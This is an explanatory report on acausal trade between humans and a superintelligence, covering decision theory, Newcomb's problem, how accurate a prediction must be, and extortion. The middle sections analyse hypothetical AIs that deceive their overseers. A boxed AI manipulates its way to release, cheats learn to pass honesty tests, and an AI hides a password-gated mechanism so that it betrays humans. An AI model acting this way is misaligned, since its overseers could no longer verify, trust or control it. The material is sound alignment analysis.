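# Can acausal trade occur with a superintelligence that one cannot fully model?

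## What is acausal trade, and why must each party model the other?

Acausal trade is an exchange between two agents who cannot contact or affect each other. Each gives something up to do what the other wants, because it expects the other to do the same in return. Nobody enforces the bargain, and neither agent ever finds out whether the other kept it. In the usual examples, the agents are so far apart that light from one will never reach the other, or they are in separate branches of a quantum multiverse.

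Acausal trade is a topic in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade*, a short reference entry, classes it as a speculative form of cooperation. The standard account is a longer article that Joshua Fox began in 2012 on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum for writing on rationality and AI. In that account, each party has to predict the other. This seems to be a problem if one party is a human civilisation and the other is a superintelligence, an agent far more capable than any human at nearly every cognitive task. How serious the problem is depends on what the predictions are for.

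### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to trade between strangers

The idea grew out of an argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells. In the one-shot version, each player chooses once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

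The donation game is the same dilemma with simple numbers. Each party may pay 1 to give the other 3.

| | The other gives | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **You give** | 2 for you, 2 for the other | −1 for you, 3 for the other |
| **You refuse** | 3 for you, −1 for the other | 0 for you, 0 for the other |

Whatever the other party does, refusing beats giving by 1, but mutual giving beats mutual refusal by 2. The game also describes ordinary exchange. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill owns a blue cap and wants a red one, while Rose owns a red cap and wants a blue one. If each values the other's cap at three times their own, the payoffs match the table once you subtract 1 from each payoff.

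In a 1983 magazine column reprinted in *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) described trying the one-shot prisoner's dilemma on twenty friends. Each friend sent in a single choice, which counted against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Hofstadter thought the right answer was to cooperate. He argued that if reasoning alone determines the answer, everyone will reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren in different counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. So either everyone cooperates and gets $57, or everyone defects and gets $19. He called players "superrational" if they reason like this and count on the others to do so too.

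Fourteen of the twenty players defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. Hofstadter complained that some of the cooperators had the wrong reasons. One had flipped a coin, and another didn't want to appear in a magazine as a defector. The result doesn't refute the argument, which is conditional on the players really reasoning alike, but it does suggest that this condition is easy to fail, even among clever people who have received the same letter. Hofstadter also noticed that a small doubt can grow. If you waver a little and think the others resemble you, you will conclude that they are probably wavering too, which gives you more reason to waver. He added that brighter players would see this sooner.

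Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* extended the argument from ideal reasoners to agents that are only similar to each other. Such an agent can infer what the other will probably do from its own conduct, or even its own source code. Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* starts from the claim that machines make real choices even in a deterministic universe. This matters here because it means an agent still makes choices when another agent can predict them.

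The remaining step was to drop the requirement that the parties be similar. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2008) complained that people have to pretend to be selfish in textbook versions of the dilemma. To make this unnecessary, he proposed a paperclip maximizer as the opponent, an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips. In his example, billions of people have a fatal disease, the only cure is a substance that can also be made into paperclips, and both sides are needed to produce it. In the LessWrong account, acausal trade is possible with such a partner. The parties need not be alike or share any goals, and neither needs to know for certain that the other exists.

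This generality makes prediction harder. Hofstadter's players could predict each other simply by assuming they were the same kind of thinker. Predicting a paperclip maximizer requires some other basis, unless the two parties reason similarly enough despite their different goals.

### Why would anyone give?

On causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, which in the donation game means refusing. Suppose the other party gives with probability *q*, which your act cannot change because the two of you have no contact. Giving is worth 3*q* − 1 and refusing is worth 3*q*, so refusing is better by 1 whatever *q* is. This holds even if the other party is your psychological twin. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, giving to a twin is auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that it is a good sign that the twin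 gives too but does not cause the twin to do so.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent should pick the act that would be the best news about the world. Here the calculation uses the probability that the other party gives if you give, and the probability that it gives if you refuse. With an exact twin, giving is worth 2 and refusing is worth 0. With a party whose choice matches yours nine times in ten, giving is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7, and refusing is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The advantage of giving shrinks as the choices match less often, and at some point it disappears.

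The logical decision theories also lead to mutual giving, but for a different reason. On these theories, an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare two such agents to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, without any signal between them. An agent deciding whether to give should therefore not imagine its own answer changing while a copy's answer stays the same. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that causal decision theorists make this mistake when they hold one act constant while varying another that is logically tied to it. They add that such ties also arise without copies, wherever somebody knows about your decision procedure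 and acts on what they expect you to do.

In the twin case, evidential and functional decision theory both recommend giving, but they require slightly different links between the parties. Yudkowsky and Soares show the difference with a medical example. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. A simple evidential reasoner gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional decision theorist keeps smoking, because the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of her decision. In a trade, a bare correlation between two strangers' acts might therefore satisfy an evidential decision theorist, while a functional one would want to know that the partner's act comes from the same reasoning as her own or from a prediction of it.

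### Acting on somebody else's prediction

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the classic case of a choice that someone has already predicted. You see a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted you would take both.

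A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the money is either there or not and the second box adds $1,000 either way. An evidential decision theorist takes one, because on the 99% figure that choice is worth $990,000 on average, against $11,000 for taking both. A functional decision theorist also takes one, because the predictor must have some representation of her decision procedure, which is in effect a twin that reaches the same answer she does. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking two boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

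David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins is a Newcomb problem for each player. If the other party's gift replaces the million and what you give up by giving replaces the thousand, Newcomb's problem becomes a donation game in which the other party is the predictor.

Acausal trade differs from Newcomb's problem in important ways. In Newcomb's problem, the player is told the predictor's rule for filling the box and her track record, so the player never has to work out what the predictor will do. The player also has nothing the predictor wants, so the predictor has no reason of her own to fill the box. In an acausal trade, each party is both player and predictor, each wants something in return, and neither is told what rule the other follows.

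### One trade, step by step

The LessWrong article has a toy example with two agents, *T*, which values time most, and *S*, which values space most. *T*'s universe has plenty of space and little time, and *S*'s has the reverse. *T* can get only a little for itself from that space, but *S* would value it highly. With the donation game's numbers, *T* can give up 1 unit of what it wants to create 3 units of what *S* wants, and *S* can do the same for *T*.

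*T* first asks whether anything like *S* exists. It has no signal to go on, so it argues from general considerations, such as that intelligence helps with almost any goal and so probably arises in many places. It then asks what such an agent would want, and concludes that *S* would want more space used for its purposes, including space in *T*'s universe. Last, it asks how *S* behaves. Suppose *T* becomes convinced that *S* spends time on *T*'s behalf if and only if it expects *T* to reciprocate, and that *S*'s expectations are accurate. If *T* gives, *S* will have foreseen this and will give too, so *T* ends up with 3 − 1 = 2. If *T* refuses, *S* will have foreseen that and will give nothing, so *T* ends up with 0. *T* therefore gives. *S* reasons the same way, and each is better off by 2 without ever learning that the other exists.

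An agent can benefit from a trade across universes only if it cares about what happens in places it will never be. People care about strangers in distant countries and about the sufferings of the long dead, but not every agent has such concerns. Yudkowsky stipulated that his paperclip maximizer counts only the paperclips in its own universe, so humans cannot get it to cooperate by making paperclips in theirs.

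A bigger worry is that the example assumes, in passing, unlimited computing power. *T* finds its best policy by considering every possible program, including *S*'s. The example gives reasonable support for the idea that trade between such reasoners is coherent, but we can learn very little from it about a party that cannot survey all programs or cannot follow what its partner's program does.

### What each party has to find out

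*T* had to estimate whether *S* exists, what *S* wants, and whether *S*'s conduct depends on *T*'s own. People are wrong to treat these as one question, because the estimates fail in different ways.

Doubt that a partner exists lowers the expected return on a gift. If *T* thinks there is only a 10% chance that such a partner exists, the expected return is at most 0.3, which is less than the 1 that *T* gives up. A favour that required less of *T* or was more valuable might still be worth doing, and Fox, in *Gems from the Wiki*, a reprint of the LessWrong article, suggests that agents weight their favours by how probable they think the recipient is. If *T* is wrong about what *S* wants, *T* still makes the sacrifice, but *S* gets something it has no use for.

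Certainty about the other two matters does not settle the question of dependence. Suppose *T* is certain that *S* exists and wants extra space. If *S* gives no matter what, *T* gets 3 by refusing and 2 by giving. If *S* refuses no matter what, *T* gets 0 by refusing and −1 by giving. In both cases, giving leaves *T* worse off by 1 because it does not change what *S* does. *T* benefits from giving only if *S* gives to those who would give back and withholds from those who wouldn't.

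In this report, an agent's *model* of another is whatever it bases its expectations of that other on, whether a proof, a simulation, statistics or an analogy with itself. Each party needs a model good enough to tell whether the other's giving depends on its own, which requires much less than knowing everything the other thinks.

According to the LessWrong account, trade requires two conditions. Both parties must be clever enough to predict each other, because if one can predict that the other will defect, neither will cooperate. They must also be close enough in power that the weaker has something the stronger would find worth trading for. The donation game assumes the second condition by making each side's gift worth 3 to the other, which is a generous assumption when a human civilisation faces a superintelligence.

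The prediction condition seems to conflict with the article's earlier claim that traders need not know what the other agents are like. Fox seems to reconcile the two by allowing rough predictions. He lists several ways to make one: knowing the other agent's source code, having a similar mental architecture, simulating the other, or working out its behaviour analytically. The least demanding version supposedly requires knowing only that the other is a powerful optimiser with a certain goal and a use for resources. The argument for this version is that if one agent could do best by defecting then so, symmetrically, could the other, and both would end up worse off. But their positions are not symmetrical if only one can predict the other, and in that case one of them might do very well by defecting. The article is a collaborative wiki page with no proofs, and one reader, commenting under the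 reprint, called it "full of dubious assertions". It is still the usual reference for the idea, and later discussions have to show how its two conditions can be met or why they aren't needed.

### Cheating, and the causal theorist's refusal

According to LessWrong, a good enough predictor foresees whether you would let the other party commit and then back out at the last moment to keep your 1. If you would, your partner will already have treated you as an agent who refuses.

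Hofstadter made much the same point by supposing that the other players' answers are already on your desk in sealed envelopes. If the reasoning that now leads you to defect is sound, it led them to defect too, so you can't defect while they cooperate. He also argued that people who resolve to abide by the roll of a die and then ignore a bad roll never made that decision, because what you do shows what you decided.

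Causal decision theorists reject all of this. They answer the complaint that one-boxers get rich by saying that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor considers only what people choose, not how they reason, and that anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists can still agree that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though they consider taking one box irrational.

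That concession doesn't extend to acausal trade. Cultivating a disposition helps in Newcomb's problem because it comes before the prediction and influences it, but changing your character can't influence a partner too distant for light to reach. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) illustrates this with a magical brand that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with every other bearer. Someone reasoning causally would decline the brand, although a common ancestor of both agents would want them both to have it. Not every causal decision theory rejects acausal trade, since *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) mentions some variants on which one agent's act does count as evidence about another's. On the ordinary version, however, there is no trade to analyse, so how to model the other party matters only to those who think that giving can be rational.

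The reply to the cheating objection is weaker when the parties are unequal, because it relies on each party being able to predict whether the other will cheat. A superintelligence may well predict a human accurately, including any last-minute change of mind. A human can't predict a superintelligence as well, and would probably not know if it planned to keep its 1.

A human who can't tell whether a superintelligence would give in return will act the same way in either case, which also undermines the superintelligence's reason to give. If the human gives in both cases, the superintelligence gets 3 by refusing and only 2 by giving. If the human refuses in both, it gets 0 by refusing and −1 by giving. The superintelligence could have a reason to give if the human were more likely to give when it would reciprocate than when it would not, but a human who cannot model it will find that condition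 hard to meet.

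## How accurate must the weaker party's model be?

A superintelligence has no reason to cooperate with a human who acts the same way whatever it would do. Most real models will fall between no predictive power and perfect prediction. To work out how accurate a model must be, let *t* be the chance that the weaker party gives if the stronger party would give in return, and let *f* be the chance that the weaker party gives if the stronger party would not.

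If the stronger party gives, it gives up 1 and receives 3 with probability *t*, so it expects 3*t* − 1. If it refuses, it expects 3*f*. It therefore does better by giving only if *t* − *f* is greater than 1/3. This gap is the weaker party's *sensitivity*, or how much more likely it is to give if the stronger party would give in return than if the stronger party would not.

| What the weaker party does | *t* | *f* | Stronger party's return from giving | Stronger party's return from refusing |
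|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Judges either kind of partner correctly 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Judges either kind of partner correctly 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

A similar condition applies to the weaker party. Giving is worthwhile for it only if the stronger party's chance of giving is higher by more than a third when the weaker party would give back than when it wouldn't. A superintelligence that predicts humans well should have no trouble making its conduct depend on theirs in this way, but it needs a reason to, which comes from the human's sensitivity. Better predictions by the superintelligence don't help, because they only give it more exact values for *t* and *f*.

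These conditions assume that each party's utility is linear, so a 50% chance of receiving 3 is worth 1.5. They also assume that there is only one exchange, so neither party can punish the other later or build a reputation. The stronger party is assumed to reason evidentially or logically rather than causally, and to be certain that the weaker party exists. If it isn't certain, it has to multiply the sensitivity by the probability that the weaker party exists. A sensitivity of 0.7 is then enough only if that probability is at least about 48%.

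### Why Newcomb's problem needs so little accuracy

The threshold of a third comes from the size of the gifts. If a giver gives up *c* hoping to receive *b*, the partner's sensitivity has to exceed *c*/*b*. In Newcomb's problem, a player who takes one box gives up $1,000 hoping to receive $1,000,000, so the predictor's sensitivity only has to exceed one in a thousand. A predictor meets this condition if it is right more than 50.05% of the time about each kind of player. The corresponding figure in the donation game is 66.7%.

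A poor model can be enough for the weaker party when the gains from trade are large. If each gift took 1 unit of value from the giver and brought the other party 1,000, humans could trade with a superintelligence that they judged correctly 50.1% of the time.

But the model has to track the particular choice you are making. If somebody fills the opaque box with $1,000,000 before you arrive, without predicting whether you will take one box or both, you should take both, even on the logical decision theories, because the contents don't depend on your choice. This holds even if that person knows your biography by heart and could predict everything else you do that week.

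Overall accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose that 95% of superintelligences would take a human's gift and give nothing back. A human who assumes that all of them would do this is right 95% of the time, but her sensitivity is zero because she also refuses the other 5%. Those 5% have no reason to give to her. A human who was right only 70% of the time about each kind would have a sensitivity of 0.4 and would be a better trading partner, even though she would make six times as many mistakes.

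### A paperclip maximizer in a box

Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, argued in 2022 that humans would fail this test with a superintelligence. He was answering a suggestion that a paperclip maximizer might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies for game-theoretic reasons. Soares thinks this misunderstands the logical decision theories, because a paperclip maximizer that follows one of them cooperates if that gets it more paperclips, not out of fellow feeling with others who reason the same way.

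In his example, a human must decide whether to release a boxed paperclip maximizer, which would then take over the reachable universe. She would like it to spend half of that universe on things humans value. The two are in contact and her decision affects the AI, so this isn't strictly acausal trade. But the AI would keep its side of the deal long after its release, when she could no longer enforce it. Its only reason to do so would be that her decision had depended on whether it would.

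Soares doubts that this situation would ever arise. He expects the AI to manipulate the human or break out, and the real decision to fall to some bureaucracy that releases the AI because a competitor is close behind. Such a bureaucracy has a sensitivity of zero, as does a human who locks the box permanently. For the sake of argument, he grants that the human is immune to manipulation and that the choice is hers.

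She looks at the AI's code and doesn't fully understand it. The AI seems to follow a logical decision theory, so she estimates a 50% chance that it will hand over half the universe. That is worth a quarter of the universe on average, which is more than she expects from the next AI somebody builds, so she opens the box.

But she would have made the same guess about a treacherous AI whose code looked the same to her. She releases honest and treacherous AIs that look alike to her, and the treacherous ones end up with twice as many paperclips. The AI later works out that she would have released it even if it had planned to betray her, so it keeps everything.

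The calculation differs slightly from the donation game, because the AI gives something up only if she releases it. An AI that would hand over half expects *t*/2 of the universe, and one that would keep everything expects *f*. The AI therefore does better by being honest only if *t* is more than twice *f*. For the human who guesses, *t* and *f* are equal, so this condition isn't met.

The same problem arises in the donation game. If half of all superintelligences gave to humans who give and the other half gave nothing, a human who always gave would gain 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 on average. But that gain depends on half of them giving, and they have no reason to give if she gives to all of them regardless.

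Soares compares people who act like this to a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. An agent following a logical decision theory defects against the rock, because the rock will do the same thing regardless. He allows one exception. Suppose an agent expects 10% of the parties it meets to be rocks, and the other 90% to cooperate only with agents who would cooperate with both them and rocks. In the donation game, exploiting the rocks would then bring 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 on average, since everybody else would refuse to cooperate, while giving to everyone would bring 2. The agent should therefore be kind to rocks, provided the others can find out how it treats them. Soares doesn't think we live in such a world, because he doubts that many powerful agents would punish a superintelligence for exploiting humans, or that those who did would have enough to offer to make up for giving up half a universe.

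### Being legible and seeming legible

An AI that would keep its side of the trade has a strong incentive to be legible, meaning built so that the human can check that it would. But an AI that plans to cheat has an even stronger incentive to seem legible, because if it convinces her it gets the whole universe instead of half.

So the human has to understand the AI well enough to see that it couldn't fake the signs of honesty she finds. Soares argues that she can't do this if the AI is a huge collection of numerical weights that nobody understands in detail, because an AI that would betray her could offer all the same arguments for its honesty as an honest one.

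Soares argues that a superintelligence could betray a human even if it might want to trade with other powerful agents who can see through it. In his story, an AI adds a few parts to its mind where the human can't follow what is going on. These parts make it cooperate only with agents who understand it well enough to read off a hidden password, "potato". Another superintelligence inspects the AI, finds the password at once and gets its cooperation. The human notices some complicated machinery that she doesn't understand, as she would in any advanced mind, and judges that the AI looks fine on the whole, but it betrays her.

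I think of the password mainly as a way to see that sensitivity belongs to a pair of agents.

An AI can keep its agreements with agents that can read its design and cheat everyone else, so a human can learn very little from its good record with other superintelligences. But adding parts to obscure the design could also lose the AI some trades, because agents that could barely follow the simpler design might no longer understand it and would then refuse to trade. Soares says he doesn't know how much obscurity would be worth that loss.

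### When cheats learn to pass the test

Suppose humans have a test to distinguish superintelligences that would give in return (keepers) from those that wouldn't (cheats), and they give to any that pass. If 90% of keepers and 20% of cheats pass, the test's sensitivity, meaning the difference between these rates, is 0.7. If receiving is worth 3 and giving means losing 1, a keeper expects 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 and a cheat expects 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A superintelligence therefore does better as a keeper, and the trade works.

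Now suppose cheats study the test and learn to pass it 65% of the time. A cheat then expects 1.95, more than the keeper's 1.7, so the trade fails. It fails whenever cheats pass more than about 57% of the time. In the boxed version, where a keeper hands over half the universe, the trade also works before the cheats study the test and fails afterwards. A keeper expects 0.45 in both cases, while a cheat's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.65.

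The relevant error rate is therefore the one for cheats that deliberately use imitation to pass the test. A 20% error rate measured on cheats that weren't trying to pass means little, because a superintelligence that stands to gain from passing will try, and it is better at finding weaknesses in the test than the humans who designed it.

Even if cheats can imitate keepers, being a keeper is the better option when raising its pass rate to 65% reduces a cheat's payoff by more than 0.25. Keepers can also make themselves easier to recognise. If 99% of them passed, a keeper would expect a payoff of 1.97, just above the cheat's 1.95. This only helps if cheats can't copy whatever the keepers do to stand out.

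Another problem with pass rates is that they describe a population, while each superintelligence cares about its own case. Soares expects that humans, if nobody could manipulate them, would approve of well-intentioned AIs more often than of other AIs. He thinks this is irrelevant because a particular AI cares whether the human's decision about it depends on what it would do.

Suppose, for example, that keepers usually have short programs, cheats usually have long ones, and the test measures only length. It might well pass 90% of keepers and 20% of cheats. But an AI with a short program passes whether or not it keeps its side, as long as it can cheat without making its program longer, so for that AI *t* and *f* are both 1. Evidential decision theory doesn't make the trade work here, because an AI that already knows its program's length learns nothing about its chance of passing by deciding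 to cheat. A test has to measure something that would change if the AI's intentions changed.

### Checking what is on offer

A human who could tell that an AI would honour its bargain would still have to check the terms. Soares first considers how much of the universe the AI would hand over. Unless the human's decision depends on that amount, an AI that would give half does no better than one that would give a tiny fraction. A rival AI might also settle for less than the human is asking, in which case the first AI could deal with the rival instead.

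Specifying what the AI should do with the human's share is also difficult. Soares imagines that humans want only diamonds. When the human asks for half the universe in diamonds, the AI asks what that means. She answers that she wants carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral pattern, and it replies that this still leaves a great deal open. What humans actually want is far harder to describe. Asking the AI to work out what they would approve of on reflection doesn't remove the difficulty, because that phrase also has to correspond to something definite in the AI's own way of thinking.

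Training the AI on examples that people have labelled good or bad might not be enough. People sometimes label something good because it deceives them, so an AI that studied the labels closely might conclude that it should aim for whatever people would *call* good. The human would have to find the right concept inside the AI's commitment and confirm that the commitment binds the whole mind, with no hidden part that will later overwrite it.

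The human needs to know that the AI has committed itself to what she meant rather than to something similar that is easier to provide. A superintelligence would probably understand what humans meant, perhaps better than they do, and it could promise to learn their concepts later. But she can't tell from the AI's understanding alone what it has committed itself to.

Soares concludes that the bargain is superfluous. Outer alignment is the problem of describing a goal whose pursuit would give people what they want. Soares thinks anyone who had solved it well enough to check such a deal could, with more work, build a friendly AI, one that wants good things for humans in the first place. It should also be easier to verify that an AI will do good unconditionally than that it will do good because of a complicated bargain.

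One might reply that checking a design is often much easier than inventing it, but a proposal by Soares largely answers this. The human could keep the paperclip maximizer suspended on a disk unless it produced code for a new AI that she could verify would devote 0.1% of the universe to paperclips and the rest to human values. If it refused, she could try another superintelligence. She could thus use her ability to check designs to get a friendly AI without designing one herself or giving away half the universe.

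The argument is persuasive for an AI in a box, where the human wants the AI to do something that a friendly AI could do instead. It is less persuasive for a distant superintelligence, because a civilisation with its own friendly AI could still gain from exchanging favours with agents in places it will never reach, although Soares has separate objections to trade between worlds. His point about sensitivity applies at any distance. Distance prevents the superintelligence from manipulating the human, but it also prevents the human from inspecting the superintelligence's code.

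### Threats against agents with weak models

The condition also applies to threats, with a more reassuring result. *Factors of extortion scenarios* has an example in which Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice can destroy all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she threatens to do it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob can't tell whether she means it, he is equally likely to pay whether or not she does, say 50%. An Alice who would carry out the threat expects 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 500 = $250, while an Alice who is bluffing expects $500. Being willing to carry out the threat gains her nothing and may cost her $500.

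Even if Bob can tell whether Alice's threat is real, he can protect himself by paying less than a third of the time when it is. Alice then loses money on average by making real threats, however good his model of her is.

People worked out this argument mainly in response to Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* reports that LessWrong readers broadly rejected the idea, and quotes a 2014 statement by Yudkowsky, who says that an AI making such a threat would much prefer that people believe it without the AI having to use any resources to follow through. A person would need to know a great deal about the AI to give it a reason to follow through. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to become a target even if they tried.

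He also pointed out that two AIs that want to cooperate have a reason to put effort into understanding each other, while the target of a threat does not, since a better model of the threatener only makes the threat more worth carrying out. So a human's weak model of a superintelligence is an obstacle to trade but a protection against threats.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), a post for LessWrong readers who find such scenarios distressing, also argues that making a specific, conditional deal with an AI would require simulating it in great detail, and that vaguely imagining some future AI isn't enough. One commenter agrees that such threats probably don't work between humans and AIs, but worries about what happens once advanced AI exists, because the argument from human ignorance would no longer apply.

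### Could a rough model be enough?

People who still worry about threats sometimes answer that they may not need a detailed model. A chess beginner who can't predict a strong program's moves can still predict that it will usually give up a pawn to save its queen. Similarly, a human might predict that a superintelligence will want resources, or want to exist, without understanding how it thinks. The same reasoning could support hopes for trade.

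The analogy fails because you can infer from the chess program's goal which piece it would rather lose, whereas keepers and cheats can have the same goal. A paperclip maximizer that keeps its bargains and one that doesn't both want paperclips, and a threatener who is bluffing wants the same thing as one who isn't. A model of only what they want therefore leaves *t* equal to *f*. With threats, a rough model doesn't even settle what the threatener wants people to do, since different possible AIs might make opposite demands.

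The rejoinder is stronger if the human asks for less. If the human wants only a share *x* of the universe, a boxed AI that would give up that share expects *t*(1 − *x*), while one that would keep everything expects *f*. For a single star system, which Soares puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, *t* has to exceed *f* by only a tiny margin to make the trade worthwhile for the AI. A human who has studied the AI can surely tell the two kinds apart at least that well.

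Soares thinks a superintelligence could examine how the human made her decision, perhaps by scanning her brain, and see that she was looking in the wrong place or had missed the password. He estimates that ruling out a chance of 10⁻²⁴ takes about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses (80 is closer), which seems feasible for an agent willing to use a star's worth of resources on the question. He grants that small requests are easier than large ones, especially if the AI cares less about its last star than its first. His view that the AI could detect her failure is a guess, and it depends on the AI having access to traces the human left. A superintelligence too distant for light from her to reach it could not scan her brain. It would have to rely on general knowledge of what creatures like humans can work out, so it might be less certain.

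In the donation game, however, the weaker party can't keep asking for less. Suppose it still gives up 1 so that the stronger party gains 3, but asks the stronger party to give up only *x*, which brings the weaker party 3*x*. The stronger party then requires a sensitivity of just *x*/3. But the weaker party loses by the exchange unless 3*x* is more than 1, even with a partner who responds perfectly to what it does. So *x* has to stay above a third, and the required sensitivity has to stay above a ninth. A weaker party that judged both kinds of partner correctly 56% of the time would just meet that requirement, as long as it stayed that accurate when the cheats were trying to fool it.

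## What can a limited agent know about a more capable one?

A human who hopes to trade with a superintelligence must judge, somewhat better than chance, whether it would give something in return. With a big enough computer, she could run a copy of it and watch what it does. But even unlimited computing power would not fully solve the problem, because the superintelligence is also trying to predict her.

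### Simulating someone who is simulating you

Suppose Alice predicts Bob by running his whole program step by step, and then makes her choice. Her computation contains all of his plus at least one more step, so it is longer. If Bob predicts Alice the same way, his computation must also be longer than hers, which is impossible. Neither would ever finish, because Alice would be simulating Bob simulating Alice, and so on. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by asking what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks.

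Size also limits how well an agent can model a more capable one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that such an agent's models have to fit inside that world. A human's model of a superintelligence has to fit in her head or computers, so it must leave out almost everything.

Both limits apply to complete simulations, and people often know what a program will do without running it. If Bob's program does a million additions and then gives regardless of the total, Alice can predict that it will give without doing the additions. Two programs can even describe each other completely without either having to be bigger than the other. For example, a programmer can write a Python program that prints a Java program that prints the original Python program.

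### What the halting problem rules out

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to any behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Reciprocating is one such behaviour, so nobody, not even a superintelligence, can have a test that correctly determines, for every possible trading partner, whether it will reciprocate.

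To see why, suppose such a test existed. You could then write a program that applies the test to its own code and does the opposite of what the test predicts. The test would be wrong about this program, whichever answer it gave.

Rice's theorem rules out only a test that always answers, never errs and covers every program. It allows a test that is right about some programs and answers "don't know" about the rest, or one that is usually right. In the donation game, the human needs to judge each kind of partner correctly only a little more than two thirds of the time.

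A superintelligence that could work out the human's test could make itself one of the contrary programs, but it would have little reason to. When the test predicted refusal, the human would refuse and the contrary program would give, losing 1 and getting nothing in return. A cheat does better by always refusing while looking like a keeper. Disguise is therefore a greater risk to the human than logical paradox. This doesn't settle whether she could prove anything about a particular partner's program.

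### Rational players who never learn to predict each other

*On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves that in some games, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other from their observed actions, whatever learning rule they use. This result holds however much computing power the players have.

Foster and Young use the example of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. *A* wins if the pennies match and *B* wins if they don't. With a prize of one dollar, both should choose at random with equal odds, and both know it. Foster and Young then replace the dollar with snacks. Two heads win *A* an ice cream cone, two tails win *A* a milk shake, and a mismatch wins *B* a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each snack.

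Suppose *B*'s record persuades *A* that *B* will play tails next, so *A* plays tails too. If *B* is a good predictor, *B* foresees this and plays heads, which makes *A*'s prediction wrong. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them randomises, and a rational player randomises only when both options are equally good for her. For example, if *B* thinks *A* has a 12.7% chance of playing heads, *B* will randomise only if *B*'s payoffs make the two options equal at exactly that probability. When the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of such an exact balance is zero, so at least one player is predicting badly.

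The full theorem covers players who plan ahead, however patient they are. It assumes two players whose interests are opposed except for small random variations in their payoffs, and a game in which both players randomize over all their options in every equilibrium. If each player knows only her own payoffs and learns only from what the other does, then it is certain that at least one player will never learn to predict the other. Foster and Young say the prediction errors are substantial some positive fraction of the time, so the players may still predict well on many occasions.

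This result is less relevant to acausal trade than one might expect from the paper's title. Players in matching pennies want to be unpredictable, whereas a keeper in the donation game wants the other party to predict it correctly. Foster and Young extend their result to every finite game whose payoffs contain normally distributed random errors, but there prediction fails only with some positive probability, because the errors might turn the game into something like matching pennies. Their rational players would be easy to predict in a single donation game, since both would refuse. The theorem also assumes that players learn by watching each other. Parties to an acausal trade never watch each other and have to reason from what they know about how the other works, which the theorem doesn't cover.

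The conflict of interest does come back when the partner is a cheat, who gains whenever the human takes it for a keeper.

### A grain of truth

Foster and Young were partly responding to a more optimistic theorem, published by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1993. It showed that players in a repeated game will learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some positive probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth.

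This condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy is a best response to her own beliefs. The strategies she considers possible for others must therefore include best responses to beliefs about those same strategies. Wyeth and colleagues describe a small set of strategies that meets it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player expects the other to cooperate until some particular day, or forever, and to defect permanently after any defection. The best reply is to do the same with a suitably chosen day, so that reply is also in the set. But a set this small is of little use against an unfamiliar opponent.

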